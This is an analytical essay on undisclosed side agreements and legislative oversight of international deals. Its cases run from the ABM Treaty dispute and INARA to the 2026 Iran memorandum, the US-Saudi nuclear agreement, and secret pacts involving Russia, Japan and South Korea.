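Ashley Deeks proposes that officials give reasons for classified decisions, but those reasons would stay inside the executive branch. The Case Act goes further, requiring officials to explain the legal basis of each agreement to Congress.

Through July 2026 the State Department justified every non-binding instrument it reported with the same statement about the president's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy. These instruments included the Islamabad memorandum with Iran of June 2026 and an understanding on military AI. The auditors found that the department did not ask agencies for more specific reasons. Giving reasons improves decisions only if somebody is likely to notice bad ones, and Congress had not scrutinised the earlier memos closely. None of the congressional staff whom Hathaway and colleagues interviewed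 had ever checked whether a law cited in a memo authorised the agreement.

Secrecy makes it harder to find someone to read an agreement. Committee lawyers must make special arrangements to see classified reports, which are kept in a secure facility. For unclassified agreements, staff rely on think tanks and advocacy groups to tell them what deserves attention. "Our scarcest resource is time," one staff member told the researchers. Outside groups cannot alert staff to classified agreements because they are not allowed to read them.

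In the case of the exemptions for Iran, members of Congress reportedly heard of the key decisions in confidence months before the public did. They may have reviewed the decisions and found them reasonable, which would have been good oversight. But voters could not tell whether their representatives had approved the exemptions, objected in private or never read them.

A committee that keeps a briefing secret can still refuse money or write conditions into a law without saying exactly why. It can also make officials more careful about what they say in public, which is probably the most valuable effect of a confidential briefing. Kissinger would have been much less likely to deny in June 1972 that there were any secret understandings if the members had already read Nixon's letter.

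Punishing a government for a bad bargain is harder, because that usually takes public support, and the committee cannot tell the public what is wrong. Legislatures could reduce the problem by letting the committee publish a short finding on each agreement with undisclosed terms, stating whether it had read them and whether any changed a duty in the published text. In January 2016, such a finding could have warned readers that Iran's 300-kilogram limit had unpublished exceptions, without describing the waste or the sludge. The committee would need to be sure it had seen every term, but the State Department is still unwilling to ask other agencies to confirm that they have handed everything over.

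## Approving an agreement without seeing all of it

When a government withholds part of an agreement from its legislature, it is hard to tell what the legislature's approval covers. The members may have approved the whole agreement, including the parts they never saw, or only the text they were given, as officials explained it. If the law entitled them to every document, they may not have approved anything. American politicians have argued for each of these interpretations since the 1980s, usually depending on whether they supported the agreement.

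### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its classified record

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, along with the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. Article V barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty described a defensive system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Under a statement published with the treaty, if either side created a system based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, the two governments would discuss specific limits on it.

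Nixon administration officials told the Senate in 1972 that Article V of the ABM Treaty also applied to lasers. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote in an answer to the Senate that the United States could develop them for fixed sites on land but not for use in space. Senator James Buckley cited this restriction as a reason to oppose the treaty and was one of two senators who voted against it.

In 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included work on weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons if they used new physical principles. Congress and NATO allies protested. Within days the administration promised to keep the programme within the older, narrower reading of the treaty for the time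 being, but it maintained that McFarlane's broader reading was legally correct.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the argument after studying the classified record of the negotiations. He concluded that Soviet negotiators had resisted American proposals to ban futuristic systems and had never clearly accepted one. He read Article V as covering only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, and the published statement as restricting only the deployment of anything newer.

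His best point was that if the Soviet Union had never agreed to stop testing lasers in space, the United States would be following a rule its rival was free to ignore, only because American officials had misdescribed the treaty to their own senators. But the Soviet government insisted that the ban covered both sides. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, also rejected the broad reading, although Paul Nitze, another member, accepted it.

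Most senators could not judge the argument at first because they had not seen the record, but the administration eventually let them read it. Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, reported in March 1987 that the record was ambiguous in places but did not justify the broad reading, and that the Senate's 1972 hearings plainly supported the narrow one. He also pointed out that if a secret record could override what officials had told the Senate, as Sofaer's approach implied, senators would have to study the whole record of every negotiation before they voted.

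Congress then restricted the programme's money to tests that fitted the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The Reagan administration never ran a test that depended on the broad reading. The dispute had more effect on the next arms treaty.

### The Senate's condition of 1988

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, but attached a condition on how the United States must interpret it.

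The condition requires the United States to follow the "common understanding" of the treaty that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate gave its consent. That understanding is based first on the treaty's text and the Senate's resolution, and second on what the president's representatives authoritatively told senators the text meant. The negotiating record is not one of its sources. A president who wants to adopt a different interpretation needs either an act of Congress or the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol. Reagan objected that the Senate could not change the constitutional rules for interpreting treaties, but in 1997 the Senate declared that the same principles apply to all treaties.

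This is a good rule against hidden interpretations. Suppose state B's ministers told its legislature that "laboratory" in the plutonium agreement meant every laboratory, and the legislature then attached such a condition. B's government could not adopt the private reading that exempts military sites. But state A could still insist on that reading under international law, so B would have to break its commitment to either its legislators or A.

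The condition is less useful against a side letter that adds a separate promise without changing the treaty's wording, as Nixon's letter about the Titan missiles did. The condition also depends on someone discovering that the private and public versions differ. Most American agreements on nuclear technology never go to the Senate as treaties, so senators have no resolution of consent to attach it to.

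### What INARA requires

Congress tried to get every document related to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal before it took effect. It passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) in May of that year, while diplomats were still negotiating. The act has no expiry date, so it also covers later agreements with Iran.

Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* gives in full INARA's definition of an agreement, which is very broad. The main agreement must relate to Iran's nuclear programme, involve the United States and commit it to some action, but it can take any form and need not be legally binding. The definition also covers annexes, side agreements, implementing documents, "technical or other understandings" and any related agreements, past or future. Unlike the Case Act, INARA treats binding and political promises the same way.

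The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains that the president must send Congress the text and all related materials within five days of reaching an agreement with Iran. The president must also send the secretary of state's assessment of whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance, and must certify that the agreement meets American non-proliferation aims and does not endanger national security.

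Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement, during which the president may not waive or reduce statutory sanctions on Iran. If Congress approves the agreement or does nothing, he may then lift sanctions as far as other laws allow. If it enacts a resolution of disapproval, which would normally require overriding a veto, he may not lift them. The agreement would survive, but Iran would not get the sanctions relief it had bargained for.

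The bar on early sanctions relief gives the president a reason to hand over the documents promptly. But the act is weakened by letting him decide first whether it applies. INARA does not define "the nuclear program of Iran" or how closely an agreement must relate to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, if the administration concludes that it need not submit an agreement, it can waive sanctions without waiting. Congress then also does not receive the regular reports on Iran's compliance that the act would otherwise require.

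### The IAEA's arrangements with Iran in 2015

The first dispute over a missing document began almost as soon as negotiators finished the Iran nuclear deal on 14 July 2015. That day, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, signed a "road-map" with Iran for settling old questions about whether it had worked on nuclear weapons. The agency published the road-map but not the two "separate arrangements" mentioned in it. One of them concerned Parchin, a military complex where the agency suspected Iran had carried out explosive tests useful for designing a bomb.

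President Obama sent the deal to Congress five days later without the two arrangements. His officials said these were between Iran and the IAEA and that the United States did not have copies. Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo, had heard about the arrangements from IAEA officials in Vienna, and they accused the administration of hiding side deals. Wendy Sherman, a chief American negotiator, later said she had seen the papers but was not allowed to keep them. The administration therefore knew roughly what they contained, and it briefed members of Congress in closed sessions.

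Amano told senators in Washington in August that he could not give them the texts. The agency's agreements with states oblige it to protect confidential information it learns through its work, and a government will share less with the agency if it expects its papers to be passed to a rival's parliament. This is a strong reason to protect what inspectors find at a site but a weaker reason to hide the procedure they will use there, though findings and procedure can be hard to separate at a military site.

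On 19 August the Associated Press reported on a draft of the Parchin arrangement and then published a transcription. Under the draft, Iranians would take the photographs, videos and environmental samples themselves and hand them to the agency. Critics said that Iran would be inspecting itself. Amano replied that they had misrepresented the agency's work. The procedures might have shown why, but he could not publish them without breaking the confidentiality he was defending.

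The arrangement produced better evidence than its critics expected. In September, Iranian technicians took the samples without inspectors beside them, following procedures agreed with the IAEA, and Amano visited the building. In December, the IAEA reported that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals. It added that Iran's earlier alterations to the site had seriously undermined verification. Letting Iranians collect the samples therefore did not clear Iran, although the IAEA could not establish everything that had happened at the site.

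The House of Representatives had resolved on 10 September, long before those results, that Obama had not complied with INARA because he had not sent Congress the arrangements. The vote was 245 to 186. Supporters argued that the review period had therefore never begun. If they were right, the president could not lift statutory sanctions until he produced documents that belonged to the IAEA and Iran.

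The House had the better reading of the definition. The nuclear deal required Iran to complete the steps in the road-map, including those on Parchin, so the arrangements were related to the deal in any ordinary sense. INARA requires the main agreement to involve the United States, but its list of related materials has no such limit. The administration's best defence was the practical one that a president cannot transmit a paper he does not hold. Even so, the president could have asked Iran during the negotiations to let Congress read the arrangements in confidence.

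The resolution changed nothing because the Senate did not join it. On the same day, Senate Democrats blocked a vote on disapproving the deal. The review period, which INARA had extended to 60 days for agreements submitted that summer, ended a week later. The United States lifted sanctions in January 2016, after the Joint Commission had agreed on unpublished exemptions of its own. No court decided whether Congress had received the complete agreement.

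### The Islamabad memorandum

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. On 17 June, after a ceasefire and weeks of talks, President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad memorandum, a three-page, 14-point document. It declared an end to the fighting and provided for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil. It also gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a final deal.

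The agreement's nuclear provisions were brief. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks. The two sides would deal with Iran's enriched uranium by a method they had yet to agree on, which would at least involve diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to immediately issue waivers for Iranian oil exports.

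On the day of the signing, the senior Democrats on three House committees wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for the full text, any side agreements, and a date by which the administration would comply with INARA (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2026). The administration sent Congress the memorandum the next day, sooner than INARA requires, but sent nothing with it.

Meanwhile, officials were describing further understandings with Iran as "gentleman's agreements". Lillis, Cohen and Holmes reported in *Secret US-Iran proposals reveal fragile path toward broader nuclear deal* that Vice President JD Vance had acknowledged that some were written down. He said this made no difference because the United States would reward Iran's conduct, not its words. Their sources said the proposals included some mutual understanding about whether Iran could continue enriching uranium, the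 most contentious question in the negotiations.

Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy, told lawmakers that there were no "side deals", but that there was a "side letter" between Iran and the IAEA, according to an Associated Press report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. In the letter, Iran invited the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, to inspect its nuclear sites and start locating the enriched uranium, and allowed him to bring American experts. Obama's officials had also distinguished in 2015 between an agreement with Washington and a document between Iran and the inspectors.

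The White House said of the other proposals that there were "no finalized agreements beyond the MOU". This may well have been true. Iran had signed nothing else, and a regional official told Lillis and colleagues that the written parts were working documents. A proposal is not a term of a deal until the other side accepts it. But then Vance and his colleagues should not have called the proposals agreements, because that suggested to the public that Iran had conceded more than the memorandum showed. If Iran had in fact made a promise about enrichment, INARA covered it, written or not.

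Lillis and colleagues also quoted the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who saw no security reason for the secrecy because the 2015 deal had made the same kind of technical information public. He thought each side wanted to avoid embarrassment at home. His explanation is plausible, and would apply to drafts as well as finished terms.

### Did the submission break INARA?

Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, two lawyers who disagree about policy on Iran, argued in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) that the memorandum plainly fell under the act and that the submission lacked the related materials, the secretary of state's verification report and the president's certification. Hollis had criticised the State Department's reporting of agreements to Congress, and Kittrie was once the department's lead attorney for nuclear affairs.

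The missing verification report may have mattered most. The memorandum had no arrangements for checking Iran's nuclear promises, apart from the reference to IAEA supervision of the diluted uranium. A candid report would have had to describe this gap, and probably also discuss Iran's letter to the IAEA, which as far as anyone outside the talks knew was the only document that gave inspectors access.

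Hollis and Kittrie added a fourth charge, that the Treasury licensed Iranian oil sales too soon. It issued the licence on 22 June, four days after the memorandum went to Congress and within the 30 days in which INARA bars sanctions relief.

The administration did not explain publicly why it disagreed. It apparently relied on an opinion that some or all of INARA did not apply, written by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. Kittrie wrote in International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that neither Congress nor the public seemed to have received the opinion. It is hard to think of a sound reason for a government to withhold its reading of a public statute, though it can have sound reasons to keep a side letter secret for a while.

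Outsiders can only guess at the reasoning. Before the text was public, the Congressional Research Service set out some arguments an administration might use. One was that an agreement with no verifiable nuclear obligations might not be related closely enough to Iran's nuclear programme. Another was that a promise to negotiate nuclear limits later might be only an "agreement to agree".

The second argument fits the clause on enriched uranium, which left the method to later talks, but not Iran's promise to keep its programme as it was, which applied at once. The first argument is better, because the memorandum provided no means of checking that promise. But Congress asked for a verification report to find out whether an agreement can be verified, so it would be odd if the act did not apply to agreements that cannot be. Unless the Justice Department had a much better argument, Hollis and Kittrie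 were probably right.

INARA applies to the memorandum whether or not it is legally binding, so its uncertain status does not help the administration. Hollis found elements of both a binding agreement and a political one in it, and the State Department later reported it to Congress as non-binding.

### The case for repealing INARA

Some supporters of the memorandum agreed that it fell under INARA and saw this as the problem. According to the article in Just Security, the act left the president three choices: ignore it, obey the part about documents but not the part about sanctions, or obey all of it and fail to deliver the immediate relief he had promised Iran. The article condemned the first two as contrary to the rule of law and the third as a threat to peace.

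The delay could last about 35 days, including the five for submission. That was tolerable in 2015 because Iran would get most of its sanctions relief only after months of dismantling equipment, and INARA exempted an earlier interim deal that was already easing some sanctions. The 2026 memorandum combined a nuclear freeze with a ceasefire, and a month is a long time to wait for the first sanctions relief under a ceasefire. The article also argued that Congress passed the act to help kill Obama's deal rather than to supervise it carefully. It called for repeal, or at least an amendment allowing sanctions relief during the review.

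The objection to the waiting period is persuasive, but it does not apply to disclosure. Congress could let a president grant limited, reversible relief during a ceasefire and still require every side letter within five days. The article's proposed amendment would do roughly that. Full repeal would also remove the only American law that expressly requires disclosure of the unwritten understandings and related papers of a nuclear deal with Iran, whether or not they are binding.

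### From July to December 2026

The truce broke down before INARA's 30-day review period would have ended. On 7 July, after Iranian attacks on three commercial ships, the United States resumed air strikes and revoked the oil licence. Hindustan Times' *US revokes Iran oil sanctions waiver, resumes strikes* quoted an American official who called the memorandum "entirely performance-based". If the review period began on 18 June, it would have run until 18 July, so the sanctions relief began and ended while the act prohibited it. If the administration had obeyed INARA, Iran would have received no oil waiver before the fighting resumed, but nobody can know whether the truce would have ended sooner.

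Trump said on 8 July that the deal was "over", but neither government formally scrapped it. Del Valle and Dymova reported in *US-Iran peace agreement in limbo after renewed strikes, sanctions* that technical talks were continuing. Later that month the United States restored its blockade of Iranian ports.

The clause that seems to have done the most damage was in the public text. Iran had promised its best efforts to give ships safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, free of charge, "for 60 days only", and was to discuss the strait's future administration with Oman. WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026) explains that Iran took this to mean it could manage traffic and perhaps charge tolls later, while the United States insisted that the strait must stay open and free. The ambiguity was visible, so Congress could have raised it in a proper review, but the missing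 side papers might have shown whether the negotiators had ever discussed it.

The 60 days ended on 17 August with no news of an extension or a final deal, according to *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (The Indian Express, 2026). The war was still unresolved in early December.

### The US-Saudi nuclear agreement

Congress has a more settled procedure for ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement before the United States can send nuclear material to another country, and the United States currently has 26 of these agreements. Each new one goes to Congress for 90 days of continuous session, the first 30 for the foreign affairs committees and the other 60 for the whole Congress. An agreement that meets the act's standard conditions then takes effect unless both houses have passed a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

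In July 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed an agreement under this section. Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal, reviewed the unclassified papers. Congress received:

- the agreement itself, which lasts 30 years;
- the text of a separate US-Saudi agreement on inspections by the IAEA;
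- an assessment of the risk that the deal would help spread nuclear weapons, in a public and a classified version;
- a memorandum from the secretaries of state and energy, and a letter from the head of the nuclear regulator;
- two side letters on carrying out the agreement, both classified.

Congress received far more about the Saudi deal than it had about Iran, but the main text was classified when it arrived. Winkie, Cohen and Jaramillo, in *Trump admin sends Saudi nuclear deal that includes enrichment pathway to Congress*, reported that people familiar with the process called this unprecedented. The administration soon declassified the text, but FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) confirmed on 4 September that the two letters were still secret.

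AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026) noted that some earlier agreements also had classified annexes. But Andrea Stricker, who co-wrote the report on Iran's exemptions and is now at FDD, told Winkie and colleagues that the classified part is traditionally the detailed non-proliferation analysis. That analysis is the American government's own judgement of a deal, whereas a side letter is part of what the two governments agreed.

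#### What the side letters may contain

In July, an administration official told CNN that the letters were "commercially or otherwise sensitive". One reportedly elaborates on Saudi Arabia's promise to favour American suppliers. Such details may deserve protection as commercial secrets, though the published agreement already commits Saudi Arabia to "qualified suppliers".

The greater concern is uranium enrichment. Under the published text, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would at first be limited to 5 per cent, and a further study could raise the limit to 20 per cent. According to American press reports, the United States might build a "black box" plant whose technology Saudi staff could not access, but if the study did not support such a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment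 on its own or with another supplier after ten years. The published agreement contains neither arrangement, but the Arms Control Association suspects that one of the letters contains them.

Whether a ten-year clause would weaken the agreement depends on who promised what. International law already allows Saudi Arabia to enrich its own uranium if it accepts inspections, so a Saudi promise to wait ten years would add a restraint. If the United States had instead promised not to object after ten years, the clause would be a concession that other countries in the region would want to know about. If the clause exists, only people who have read the letters can tell which promise it contains.

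Eighteen senators, including the Republicans Rand Paul and John Kennedy, asked the administration on 16 September to declassify the letters, but it declined. According to Reuters' *US senators call for release of more information*, the senators noted that the government had made dozens of such agreements without withholding this kind of information.

Senator Jeff Merkley, who leads the opposition to the agreement, had read the letters. "There's no reason they should be secret," he said in WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. "I just can't talk about why I think that." He may be right, but his opposition gives him an obvious motive to object to the secrecy.

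#### Terms that Congress may not have seen

Brad Sherman, a senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a more serious complaint after reading both parts of the agreement. He said in his office's *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal* (2026) that the classified part had a blank page labelled "to be filled in later". He concluded that the president had not met the Atomic Energy Act's requirement to submit the whole agreement. The House made a similar argument in 2015, but here the missing text may not exist yet. Sherman's is only one opponent's account of a page that outsiders cannot see. An administration official maintained that the agreement had every non-proliferation term that the act requires.

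If the page really is blank, secrecy is only part of the problem, because even legislators with full access would be letting the two governments write a term after the review had ended. The published enrichment clause has a milder form of the same defect. It also leaves an important decision to a later agreement between the governments, but it does so openly, and members can vote against the deal for that reason.

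Trump added another uncertainty on 23 July, the day after he announced the agreement, when he said it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia's joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have established relations with Israel. The documents apparently contain no such condition. It is not in the published agreement, and congressional aides said that nothing in the pact dealt with the subject. The president can still impose the condition in practice by refusing to complete the final exchange of diplomatic letters, but Congress cannot hold him to it.

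The 90-day period began on 14 September and was due to end on 13 December, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Merkley and Senator Ed Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval in October. As of 3 December, the Senate had not voted on it, and even its sponsors' allies doubted that they could override a veto.

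Congress could instead pass a resolution of approval with conditions, or a separate law restricting exports, as it did for a nuclear agreement with China. Borrowing from the INF condition of 1988, it could use either one to provide that no side letter may loosen a duty in the published agreement. If Congress lets the 90 days run out, the agreement can take effect with its side letters, and there will be no official record of what Congress understood them to mean.

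## How undisclosed terms come out and what follows

The two side letters to the US-Saudi nuclear agreement could stay secret for decades, or a newspaper could print them next week. How a hidden term comes out affects how much of it the public sees and whether the people who hid it are still in office to answer for it.

### Channels of exposure

Leaks to the press mostly expose terms that are recent, written down and useful in a current political fight. Someone with access has to want the term known, and reporters trust a document more than someone's memory. The private SALT papers reached a newspaper within two years, and a draft of the Parchin arrangement leaked while Congress was still reviewing the Iran deal. The leaker also chooses which pages to release, so readers may see a damaging sentence without the one that qualifies it.

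Legislative inquiries are best at finding commitments that leave visible traces, such as bases, troops and military aid. Senator Symington's subcommittee found agreements of this kind after 1969. A committee is much less likely to find a promise that has not yet been acted on, and it may have to keep its findings secret.

A new government inherits its predecessor's files and may publish secret terms to embarrass it, as the Bolsheviks did in 1917. It is more likely to publish terms that a rival political party agreed to and denied than terms that it still needs or that its own party also hid.

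The partner state has its own copy and tends to disclose terms that embarrass only the other side or that it no longer needs. Opened archives eventually reveal routine agreements that nobody would bother to leak, but they do not contain promises that nobody recorded, and governments withhold files they still consider sensitive. According to the Clinton Library's *Russian American Aide Memoire*, most of the library's records on a 1995 understanding with Russia are still closed.

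Spoken promises usually come out only when a participant talks, as Kennedy's speechwriter did about the Jupiter missiles. Such an account can prompt others to look for documents, so a single exposure may have several sources.

### Russian arms for Iran, 1995 to 2000

In September 1994 President Boris Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton that Russia would sign no new contracts to sell arms to Iran. Vice President Al Gore and Russian prime minister Viktor Chernomyrdin settled the details in June 1995, when they signed an aide-memoire, a diplomatic note recording what two sides have agreed, in Moscow. Russia would complete its existing contracts by the end of 1999, and an annex listed the remaining deliveries. In return, the United States supported Russia's entry into a new arms export regime, later called the Wassenaar Arrangement. It also said it was prepared to take "appropriate steps to avoid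 any penalties to Russia" under American law for the listed deliveries, according to passages quoted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Gore-Chernomyrdin Diplomacy* (2001).

The outline of this bargain was public from the start. The White House announced in a fact sheet that Russian deliveries would end "within a few years", and a senior State Department official described the deal in a speech that July. The two governments kept the text confidential, including the exact deadline, the list of weapons and the assurance about penalties.

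They handled Russia's nuclear trade with Iran similarly. Yeltsin had promised in May 1995 not to sell Iran centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In December, Chernomyrdin wrote to Gore that information about the nuclear relationship was "not to be conveyed to third parties, including the U.S. Congress", Wagner (2000) reported in *GOP Says Gore May Have Violated Law in Russia-Iran Nuclear Deal*.

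The New York Times published parts of the aide-memoire on 13 October 2000, less than four weeks before the presidential election in which Gore was the Democratic candidate. The Washington Times then published Chernomyrdin's letter.

Republicans accused Gore of promising to ignore a law he had sponsored. The 1992 law required sanctions on countries that supplied Iran with "destabilizing numbers and types" of advanced conventional weapons. Critics pointed to a submarine that Russia had delivered in 1997. The administration replied that the Pentagon had reviewed the annex in 1995 and found nothing destabilising in it, so there were no sanctions to waive. But a third leaked document contradicted this. In January 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had written to her Russian counterpart, Igor Ivanov, that without the aide-memoire Russia's sales "would have been subject to sanctions". Arms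 Control Today's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal* quotes the official explanation that Albright was giving a stern warning.

The administration was probably right about the law. Anthony Cordesman, a defence analyst who had advised Gore's Republican co-sponsor, John McCain, also thought that Iran had received no destabilising weapons. But if the assurance conceded nothing, officials could have shown it to the relevant committees in 1995 without much harm.

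Officials denied that they had kept the deal secret, citing the fact sheet and a briefing for a House committee. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, answered that nobody had told him, the committee's senior Democrat or their staff that Gore had signed a binding agreement. Senator Joe Biden argued that the American side had given only a political assurance, which the Case Act did not then require the government to report. Helms replied that a Russian embassy official had told the committee's staff that Moscow considered the document binding.

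Some of the outrage was for show. Senator Sam Brownback said he first learned of the agreement from The New York Times, but eight days before the article appeared he had told a hearing that the United States had "pledged to avoid any sanctions". An aide explained that Brownback had meant he first learned of the written agreement from the Times.

Eleven former senior officials from both parties' administrations said they were "deeply disturbed" that the United States had accepted the arms sales, and found it "incomprehensible" that the administration had not fully informed even the committees cleared for highly classified briefings. One of them, Henry Kissinger, had kept the private SALT papers from Congress.

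Nobody was formally held to account. The State Department offered to show the documents to congressional leaders only, and Republicans rejected the offer. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Arms-to-Iran Agreements Continue in Spotlight* (2000) records that on 1 November Republican senators failed to gather the ten signatures they needed for a subpoena. Gore narrowly lost the election, but the campaign involved too many other issues to tell how much the leak hurt him.

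On 3 November, according to the Jamestown Foundation, Ivanov notified Albright that Russia would stop observing the understanding on 1 December. The two governments had agreed to keep the text confidential, and Ivanov blamed the decision on publicity in the United States. According to Boese's *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (2000), an American official called this explanation a "pretext" and said that Russia simply wanted to be free to sell arms.

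The official may well have been right, since Russia had already missed the 1999 deadline and had agreed to about $200 million of new sales between 1996 and 1999. But that was far less than the $2.5 billion in contracts that Russia and Iran signed from 1987 to 1990. Cordesman attributed part of the fall to American pressure and the rest to Iran's shortage of money. The deal, which critics had thought too lenient, had therefore probably restrained Russia to some extent, and the leak gave Moscow a respectable excuse for leaving it.

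### American nuclear weapons in Japan, 1960 to 2010

Under the security treaty that Japan and the United States revised in January 1960, the United States had to consult Japan before introducing nuclear weapons into the country. A confidential Record of Discussion, dated 6 January, accompanied the treaty. American officials took "introduction" to mean placing weapons on Japanese soil, so they believed a warship carrying nuclear weapons could visit a Japanese port without consultation. Wampler (2009) collected declassified American documents on this reading, including an April 1963 cable in which Ambassador Edwin Reischauer reported that he had explained it to Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira.

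The United States had governed Okinawa since the Second World War. In November 1969, during negotiations to return the island to Japan, President Nixon and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato agreed in a secret minute that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back there in an emergency. Sato's private emissary, the academic Kei Wakaizumi, had arranged the minute with Henry Kissinger.

Japanese governments denied all of this for decades. They told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that since the United States had never asked for consultation, no nuclear weapons had entered the country. When interviewers asked the former prime minister Kiichi Miyazawa about the 1960 pact, he said that "I don't know" was the only possible answer, although he did know about it according to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry.

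The evidence came mainly from the American side. Reischauer described the port-call understanding to a Japanese newspaper in May 1981. Wakaizumi later published the draft of the 1969 minute in his memoirs. In 2000 the Japanese Communist Party found papers on the 1960 understanding in the US National Archives, as Japan Press Weekly's *Reveal two more documents on secret nuclear pacts* (2010) recounts. The Liberal Democratic Party, which governed for most of this time, kept denying the secret deals. In 2009, when the party was about to lose an election, several former senior diplomats came forward and confirmed them, according to Tanaka and Wampler's *Nuclear Noh Drama*.

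The new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered a search of the files that September. The inquiry by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2010) covered 4,423 files and concluded that the two governments had probably just understood the port-call question differently. Okada also appointed six outside scholars. Kitaoka, Hatano and colleagues (2010) explained in *いわゆる「密約」問題に関する有識者委員会報告書* (the report of the expert committee on the "secret pacts") that the ministry's staff had used only ministry papers and had withheld judgement where no document was decisive. The scholars were willing to go further and infer what had happened from other evidence.

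The panel reported on 9 March 2010 that the American and Japanese governments had deliberately left open whether ships carrying nuclear weapons could enter Japanese ports without prior consultation. The United States would neither confirm nor deny that a ship carried nuclear weapons, so a duty to consult would have kept its fleet out of those ports. Japan's leaders could not publicly give up consultation, because after Hiroshima and Nagasaki most of the public strongly opposed nuclear weapons. Each government knew the other's position and helped keep the difference from the public. The panel called this a secret pact "in the broad sense", meaning one that rested on tacit agreement. It also confirmed a written minute from 1960 that let American forces fight from Japanese bases without consultation if war broke out in Korea.

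The panel doubted, however, that the 1969 minute was a secret pact, because it added little to the published communiqué and Sato apparently never passed it on to his successors. Okada disagreed, and he had the better case, since the leaders of two countries had made a specific promise about nuclear weapons and hidden it, even if the promise lapsed when Sato left office.

Nobody was punished in Japan either. The prime ministers of 1960 and 1969 had died long before. The panel condemned the government's "dishonest explanations, including lies", as translated in Tanaka's *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift* (2010), but asked readers to take the pressures of the Cold War into account. It also found that important papers were missing. The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010) reported that Kazuhiko Togo, a former head of the ministry's treaties bureau,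 told the Diet he had left his successor 58 documents on the subject in five red boxes. Historians might never have reconstructed the port-call understanding if the only copies had been in Tokyo.

Klingner (2010) complained in *Politics of Well-Known Japanese "Secrets" Risk American Nuclear Umbrella* that the report gave the new ruling party a convenient way to attack the old one. That is probably true, but governments without this motive had left the matter alone for half a century.

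The port-call understanding lasted ten years after Reischauer's interview first exposed it, because Tokyo denied his account and American ships kept visiting. It lost its purpose in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush decided to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from the navy's ships, so by 2010 its disclosure could do little military harm. Okada said that he expected no effect on the alliance, and he changed the official position, admitting that the government could not rule out that nuclear weapons had entered Japan.

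### The promise behind a reactor sale, 2009 to 2018

At the end of 2009, South Korea won a contract worth 20 trillion won to build four nuclear reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Before the award, the two governments had concluded a secret memorandum in which South Korea promised the UAE military help in a crisis. Kim Tae-young, the defence minister at the time, later said that South Korean troops were to intervene automatically if the UAE became involved in a military conflict, and to train its forces in peacetime. He said the UAE had treated the reactors and the military promise as a package, so South Korea could not have won the contract without making the promise.

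South Korea's constitution requires the National Assembly to approve any dispatch of troops abroad. Kim feared that the Assembly would refuse and that the reactor bid would fail, so he insisted on keeping the promise secret from it. In December 2010 the ruling party pushed one visible part of the arrangement through the Assembly, over strong protests from the opposition. This was the deployment of a special forces unit, called Akh, to train Emirati soldiers. Assembly members had not been told of the promise to fight when they voted.

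Officials who had served under Lee Myung-bak, the president at the time, denied any secret deals connected with the reactors. In December 2017 the chief of staff of the new president, Moon Jae-in, made an unexplained trip to the UAE, and the press began to speculate about the reason. Kim then admitted the promise in a newspaper interview published on 9 January 2018. He defended the secrecy, saying it "was the best choice for the national interest" at the time (Kim 2018, *Ex-defense minister admits secret military deal with UAE*).

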